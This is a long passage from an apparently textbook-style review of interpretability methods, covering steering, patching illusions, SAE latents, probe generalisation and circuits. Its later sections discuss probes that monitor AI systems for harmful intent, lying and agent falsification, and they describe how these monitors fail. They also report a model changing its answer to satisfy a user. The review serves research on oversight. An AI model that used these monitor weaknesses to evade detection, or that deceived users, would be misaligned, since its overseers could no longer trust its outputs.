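### When did the model learn it?

Dating a feature by the model's output can give too late a date. The readout, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores, also starts out random. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia 1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model scored "is" above the correct "are". When they multiplied the same activation by the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The activation already contained the information, but the readout at that step didn't yet express it.

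In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised between roughly steps 500 and 1,600 (about 0.4% to 1.1% of training). In the same period, Ge et al.'s features began to form and Pythia 1B learned much of its verb agreement. He et al. then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The outputs caught up with the activations sooner when the readout learned faster, but the final loss hardly changed. An abrupt improvement in a model's answers may therefore mark when the readout caught up rather than when a feature formed.

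## Does the model use the features that are found?

Training can leave information in a model's activations that no later layer uses. Researchers test whether the model uses a feature by changing an activation partway through the model and seeing how the output changes.

### Three ways to intervene

Let d be the feature's direction, a vector of length 1, and let x be an activation. Ablation removes the feature by subtracting the activation's projection on d:

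x − (x·d)d

Steering adds more of it, in an amount α that the researcher chooses:

x + αd

Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another. Researchers can replace x completely with x′, the activation from the other prompt, or copy only the part along d:

x + (x′·d − x·d)d

With an SAE, d is the decoder direction of a latent. Researchers often set the latent to a fixed strength, which they call clamping, and add the SAE's error back so that nothing else changes.

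In the earlier example with two features, a French question had the activation (1, 2), where the first number represents "French" and the second represents "question". The table shows what each intervention does to this activation along the true French direction, (1, 0), and along (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of the two features.

| Intervention on (1, 2) | Along (1, 0) | Along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
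| Ablation | (0, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Steering with α = 1 | (2, 2) | (1.6, 2.8) |
| Patching from an English question, (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.64, 1.52) |

For the ablation in the last column, the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so we subtract 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76).

A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a matching description. A description can fit a latent that merely accompanies whatever the model uses, but if a researcher changes one direction and the output changes, the intervention caused it, though the direction may still be wrong. Both ablations in the table remove "French", but the second also removes most of "question". A researcher who checked only for French would count both as successes.

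Steering with a large α can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. Ablation stays closer to normal use because it removes only what is already there, but an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work in which later parts of a model took over when researchers disabled an earlier one.

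### A patch that wakes an unused pathway

Patching seems safer, since it uses values from real prompts. But Makelov and colleagues showed that it can succeed with a direction the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values and then outputs x again:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first copies the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

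Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third unit. The projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patched values are

(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although the patch never touched the unit that carries the signal. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and wrote part of it into the second, which no real input ever activates. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

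They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They found the direction using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

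| What they patched | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream after it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The ignored part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. This layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a part as ignored if the three most important later attention heads did not use it to compute their attention weights. The MLP patch lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so an effective patch doesn't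 prove that the layer learned anything relevant.

The illusion could also mislead researchers about where a model stores facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". These directions also stopped working without their ignored part. Earlier research had found that editing a layer's weights could change a fact even when the layer did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues explain that such an edit, too, can open a new pathway instead of altering the existing one.

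### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as a normal part of how networks spread information over many units.

They applied the test to the toy network's third unit, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues accept as the correct direction. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the remaining part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

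However, this result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, and write that this makes the discrepancy larger. But if we rescale it and repeat the patch, the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction v passes too, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector that points the same way as the correct direction. With a single output, the output can depend on only one direction, so this network is too small for the test to separate the two cases.

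Their objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, though the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three with effects of this size would together change the answer. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it probably would not have worked on others.

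The two groups agree on most of what happens inside GPT-2. Both found the order of the names in the residual stream at the same layer, where patching one direction changed 70–75% of answers, and both found hardly any sign of it in the MLP. Wu and colleagues even expect directions like v to be common. The groups disagree about whether such a direction belongs in an explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that v would look like the correct direction if we rotated the toy network's coordinates, and that their argument treats MLP layers and attention heads as meaningful units.

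The whole-layer patch is the best evidence on whether the model uses this MLP layer to track the order of the names. It inserted an activation that the layer actually produces on the other prompt, and the model's prediction did not shift towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all earlier information at that token has to pass through, and confirming the result by other means.

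### From demonstrations to a benchmark

In the most famous steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues (2024) clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the latent's direction could greatly change the output. It was weaker evidence about the latent's normal role, because the model never activates it that strongly by itself.

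In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic applied the difference of means to character traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They compared responses that showed a trait with responses that did not, using system prompts to encourage the trait in the first set and discourage it in the second. Adding the resulting "persona vector" made a model show the trait more, and subtracting it made the model show it less.

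To see how often steering works, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested it on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from automated descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, they steered the model while it followed ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose the best strength and five to measure the result. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the scores were combined as

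overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this scoring in later experiments in *Steering LLMs?*. They steered a model with an "alcohol" latent and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking, and the response scored 1.5. When they steered with a "China" latent and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 because it didn't follow the instruction.

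Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detected a concept in a passage, where guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
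| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting's lead matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it provides little evidence about features because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison between the SAE and the difference of means is more relevant because both methods add a single direction. The SAE did worse, even though it needs far more compute to train.

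The probe's results are a reason to be cautious about treating detection as evidence that the model uses a feature. The probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method but steered the model less well than the SAE. Similarly, choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score.

### Better labels and better choices

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly caused the SAE's low score. Steering with a latent that has a clear effect can still fail if the latent's description is wrong.

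Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the latents' descriptions. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents to the tags users had given the posts. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

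This is only a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the new concepts were popular topics with simple names and were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. The researchers also could not get good steering from Llama 3.1 8B. But leaving out the check for effects on the output made little difference on Gemma, which suggests that better labels produced most of the improvement.

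In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with clearer latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they had a language model describe 1,000 latents and test the descriptions, then steered with 100 of those latents and scored the results as in AxBench.

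Their main measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of SAEs. It is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse and 0 if there is no relationship. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 with about 50 active latents per token) and disappeared at about 820 active latents (−0.05).

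Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Latents chosen this way steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by the best earlier criterion, and the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. Because the study compares whole SAEs, it does not show whether the more interpretable latents within one SAE steer better than the others.

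### Coffee and coffins

Averages can hide how steering goes wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined individual latents in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some latents worked well. One described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita without steering, and with coffee when the latent was turned up.

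Another latent, described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when they suppressed the latent, it used "casket" instead. The latent seems to track the letters "coff" rather than the drink. Here the intervention showed that the latent had a consistent effect and that its description was wrong.

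Other latents responded unpredictably to the strength of steering:

| Description of the latent | Start of the text | Completions as the strength rises |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | baseball (0), soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita (0), coffee (5), hot tea (6 and 8) |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird (0), American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

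Descriptions were also a poor guide to which latent to choose. One layer had five latents whose descriptions mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each description, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The matching latent was the most active of the five for only two of these sets of words.

The researchers chose these cases as warnings and did not estimate how often steering fails. They also generated text with some randomness and a single fixed seed, so a switch from baseball to soccer might not recur with another seed. Still, the cases show that a convincing demonstration on one prompt at one steering strength is weak evidence that a latent will behave as described elsewhere.

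### What a latent reads and what it writes

A latent's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, but the effect of steering with it depends on what it adds to the residual stream. These can differ because a latent has separate encoder and decoder directions. Even if both directions are the same, later layers may use that direction for something other than what the description says. For example, a latent that is active on "San" might make "Francisco" more likely.

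Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare the two sides using only the weights, without running any text through the model. They calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input score = the latent's encoder direction · the token's embedding

output score = the latent's decoder direction, rescaled · the token's row in the readout

The tokens with the highest input scores should activate the latent, and those with the highest output scores should become more likely when it is active. Liu and Deng count a latent as "semantic" on the input or output side if its scores on that side are concentrated on a few tokens and the top tokens are spelled alike and have similar embeddings.

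In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many latents were semantic on the input side and almost none on the output side. The input share became negligible after the first third of the model, while the output share rose to more than 50% in the last layer. Early latents mostly recognise tokens, and late ones mostly predict them. In the Gemma 2 models, the results for the two sides were similar, partly because these models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma's latents were semantic on the output side. The exact shares depend on thresholds that the researchers set by inspecting examples, but the trends across layers hardly changed when they adjusted them.

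They then tested the predictions by ablation. In each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 latents that were semantic on the output side and set each to zero on the prompt that activated it most. They measured the change in the score of the token that the latent should affect most. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and matched in size. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latents.

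This confirms that the weights predict a real effect on the output. But the test favours latents that directly change the probability of particular tokens, so the model may still use the others even though their measured effects are small. Liu and Deng point out that a latent can also change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to. It might change what information one token draws from others, or make later tokens more likely to attend to that token. Neither effect has to show up as a recognisable set of words, either in the text that activates the latent or in the tokens it makes more likely.

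## Does a feature found on some prompts hold on others?

Researchers usually describe a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly, and they fit a probe to a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts. A deployed model will process text unlike either sample. A description or probe can fail on such text, and researchers may not notice until they test it there.

### Descriptions that fit one collection of text

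Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the early language model BERT. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers in one final-layer activation. They called each number a neuron, though it is a coordinate of the activation and not a hidden unit in an MLP. They then looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different meanings:

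| Collection | Sentences with the highest values |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | What a particular song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events introduced by a date |
| Novels | Somebody taking an object out of a pocket or case |

Across all four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns 80% of the time for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in a region along a given direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common whatever the direction represents.

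Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, 23–30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

This result doesn't carry over directly to SAE latents, because there was never much reason to expect single coordinates to have meanings. But descriptions of latents can go wrong in a similar way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent whose automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but which separated places in Italy from other places with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that the latent gives a higher reading on a random text with the property than on a random text without it,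 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent seems to respond to Italian things in general, and the passages used to describe it perhaps happened to contain Italian researchers.

### Latents that are silent when they should be active

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the name "feature absorption" to the problem that makes the latent for L words miss "lion". They traced a case of it in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for that particular word was active instead.

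The model could still spell "short". The researchers compared the latents with the direction of a probe for "starts with S". The "short" latent was only about a fifth as well aligned with this direction as the main latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

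The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that 25 of every 100 tokens start with S, and five of those 25 are "short". Let "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular features of strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature has a penalty of 25 + 5 = 30, before multiplying by λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can represent both with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, and the first latent can be inactive on "short". The penalty falls to 20 + 5 × 1.41 = 27.1, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

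Chanin and colleagues saw this happen when they trained an SAE on artificial activations with the same frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one correctly. Absorption therefore needs a hierarchy, in which one feature appears only with a more general one. Hierarchies are common in language, and the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more frequent in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

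Reading the passages that activate a latent can't reveal such a gap, because the missing words are not among them. The researchers needed a probe with its own labels to find that the latent missed "short". Labels are easy to get for spelling. But a latent for deception could miss one kind of deception, and an auditor would need examples of that kind to notice.

### Cues that accompany the property

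A probe is trained on labelled examples, but it may learn something that merely correlates with the labels. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on probes for harmful intent in users' prompts. They took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions.

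Testing on held-out prompts would not have revealed this, because prompts held out from the same two datasets have the same difference in formatting. The researchers noticed it by reading the latent's description, and then removed such differences.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so an SAE latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers could have found the flaw without an SAE, because an ordinary probe also gave its highest readings on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

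### SAE latents against ordinary probes

An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can combine many weak cues. A probe limited to a few SAE latents can combine fewer, and it might hold up better on new text if those latents are the model's real concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe using only those latents. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly. In most tests, they selected whichever method did best on validation data and checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result.

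| Condition | How they varied it | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of them flipped | No average improvement |
| New kinds of text | Eight tasks with changed languages, names or difficulty | Often worse than a linear probe |

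A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation of the same text. It was not active on the French phrase, and it was less active on each of the other translations tested than on the English. Templeton and colleagues had found latents in Claude that responded to one concept in several languages, but this has to be checked for each latent.

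An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that that study used a single dataset and a weak baseline. In their own tests, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when every method read only the last token. Their share of wins rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all the tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

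Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract property, whether the model has enough information to answer a question. They trained on 2,000 reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset, using Gemma 2. On other SQuAD questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. They then tried four other kinds of question, including equations with an undefined variable and requests for the age of a celebrity or an unknown person.

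Both methods had uneven results. Several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents did reasonably well on celebrities, where the probe did badly, but latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other sets. The SAE did have good latents for some of those sets, but a search based on SQuAD did not select them. So when a feature fails on new text, the SAE may still have a better one.

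Smith and colleagues made the most demanding comparison. Their new prompts came from different datasets and included two jailbreaks that were absent from training, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. A linear probe trained on 4,046 examples had an AUC of 0.999 on the 3,850 new ones. No single latent could match the linear probe, even on the training data. Probes with about 20 latents matched it on the training data but did worse on the new prompts.

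This is partly because the SAE discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations reduced the drop on new prompts to 0.039.

These results contributed to DeepMind's decision to work less on SAEs. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten a linear probe, because a classifier built from a few sensible concepts need not generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and are now less sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe. The model might also have a concept close to "harmful intent" that doesn't exactly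 match the one people used to label the data.

The objection is fair for the overall comparison. The probe's better performance shows that a few latents are a poor way to detect harmful intent, but it is little evidence about whether those latents are the model's own features. The objection does not explain away the failure of the living-room latent, whose description was wrong about French.

### Is there a direction for truth?

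A detector for false statements would be more useful if one direction represented truth across all topics and sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported evidence for such a direction. Their probes, trained on simple true and false statements, transferred to other topics and sentence structures. Other researchers found that probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" failed on negated sentences, and that probes for different tasks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions.

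Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that whether a truth probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so it consistently took true ones for false and false ones for true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

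They explain this with two directions that an earlier study had identified. The first tracks truth in every sentence, while the second flips when the sentence contains "not". We can think of the second as tracking whether the city is in the country, which matches truth unless the sentence contains "not". In layer 7, the second direction accounted for about four times as much of the truth-related variation as the first (0.38 against 0.1). In later layers, the first accounted for more. In the example below, the early probe gives the second direction four times the weight of the first, and the later probe gives the first four times the weight of the second.

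| Statement | City and country match | True | Early reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | +1 | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |

Both probes classify the first two statements correctly, so a test using only plain statements could not distinguish between them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether a probe fails on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Differences between layers could also explain some of the earlier disagreement.

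Even at the right layer, a probe can do poorly on more complex versions of the statements it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues gave the model statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. On these, a probe trained on two-city statements reached an AUC of only 0.57, while one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore did contain information about whether the five-city statements were true, but in a form that the first probe could not detect. Probes for arithmetic with one operation also did much worse with two or three.

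The wording around a statement also mattered. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before it, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the old one, and the old probe performed much worse in some layers. All four models they tested have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the decline on those statements.

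*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more kinds of truth. Its statements were true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the other four. This is the best evidence so far that the kinds have something in common.

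In two other situations, the same probes had an AUC of about 0.55, little better than guessing. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise gave a different one. In the second, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's request and counted as a lie. The AUC there should have been close to 0 if the probes tracked only literal truth, and close to 1 if they tracked honesty towards the user.

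In the first case, the model might not be lying. An expert's opinion might have changed its belief as well as its answer, and a good lie detector should then not flag the answer. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its belief, but they cannot observe that belief directly.

When they trained one probe on all the situations together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones, and that training on a single kind of truth may fail to find the general ones. But they tested the joint probe only on situations that its training data covered. Like the probe for "French question", it might combine several features. Steering gives some support to this possibility. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly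 reduced it. The researchers suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use them.

They also found that the gap between kinds of lying grew in later training. Probes for definitions, logic, facts and fiction scored 0.74 on the answers changed for a user before the 70B model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A probe that passes its tests on one version of a model may therefore need testing again on the next.

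### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than falsehood, because it depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reviews eight earlier probes and notes that they differ mainly in their training data. Some that were presented as deception probes learned from data that only distinguished lies from honest answers.

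*Rift* (2026) shows how a test of generality can mislead. The researchers collected a small Qwen model's honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. But the format was the same across subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the structure of the answers instead of anything specific to deception.

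Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a universal deception probe is a sensible goal. Their best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over the starting point, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, though experiments on artificial data suggested that a developer who knew the type in advance could reach it. The pair of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which types of deception worry them and train a probe for each, but this approach provides no probe for types that developers don't anticipate.

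A probe with a high AUC can also be a poor detector when few false positives are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents on records of Gemini at work and found an AUC of 0.979. With its threshold set to flag 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's records, so it can show that the text contained signs of falsification, but not what Gemini represented internally at the time.

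### When the property is rare

As with neurons that rarely fire, even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the correct ones when a property is rare. Take a detector that catches 95% of deceptive texts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and suppose that one text in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 texts:

| | Number of texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 999 |

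Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are right. For half of them to be right, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest text in 1,000. If one text in ten were deceptive, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A score on a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in practice.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and examines only the flagged texts, it will keep about 90 of the 95 deceptive ones and 10 of the 999 honest ones, so about 90% of the texts still flagged will be deceptive. But this assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently. Two probes that learned the same misleading cue from the same data would flag many of the same honest texts.

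The 1% false alarm rate in *AgentDecept* is per turn. If an agent takes 20 turns and false alarms are independent, about 18% of entirely honest runs will trigger at least one.

### What to report

A researcher who claims that a feature is general should fix the direction and threshold, then test them on new topics, formats, languages and text lengths, changing one at a time where possible. *Rift* changed the topic but kept the format, and the living-room latent would have passed tests on any number of new topics in English. The researcher should also report misses and false alarms separately for each kind of text, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini. A single average would have hidden their linear probe's poor performance on harmless security questions and very long prompts.

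Showing that a detector has a low error rate also takes many examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used 300 examples for each of their new kinds of text. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest texts has a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of that size. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 honest texts without a false alarm, for each language or format that the claim covers.

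## Do different tasks and models share the same internal parts?

Explaining a language model would be much easier if it used the same parts for many tasks, and easier still if other models had those parts too. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if each task had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. To test whether tasks share parts, researchers have to find circuits for several tasks and compare them.

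### How to find a circuit

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads the model uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and Makelov and colleagues later tested SAEs and patching on it. The search had four steps.

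1. **Choose a measure.** They subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.
2. **Patch one head at a time.** They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change affect the final scores directly, but not through other heads, and checked whether the difference fell.
3. **Work backwards.** Once they had the heads that directly affect the answer, they used the same kind of patching to find the heads that affect those heads.
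4. **Test what remains.** They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness.

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
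| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Use that copied information to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
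| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are disabled |

The researchers discovered the last group when they disabled all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over.

Backups like these mean that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without including everything the model uses for it. If a model had two identical circuits running side by side, either one would reproduce the behaviour, but an explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both their circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed as whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly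 as large as the original difference of 3.56. The analysis also left out the MLPs, although the model could not do the task when the researchers disabled every MLP after the first layer.

### The same heads in another task

Merullo and colleagues compared this circuit with one for a task that looks quite different. The prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after finding that it has essentially the same circuit for the Mary and John sentences.

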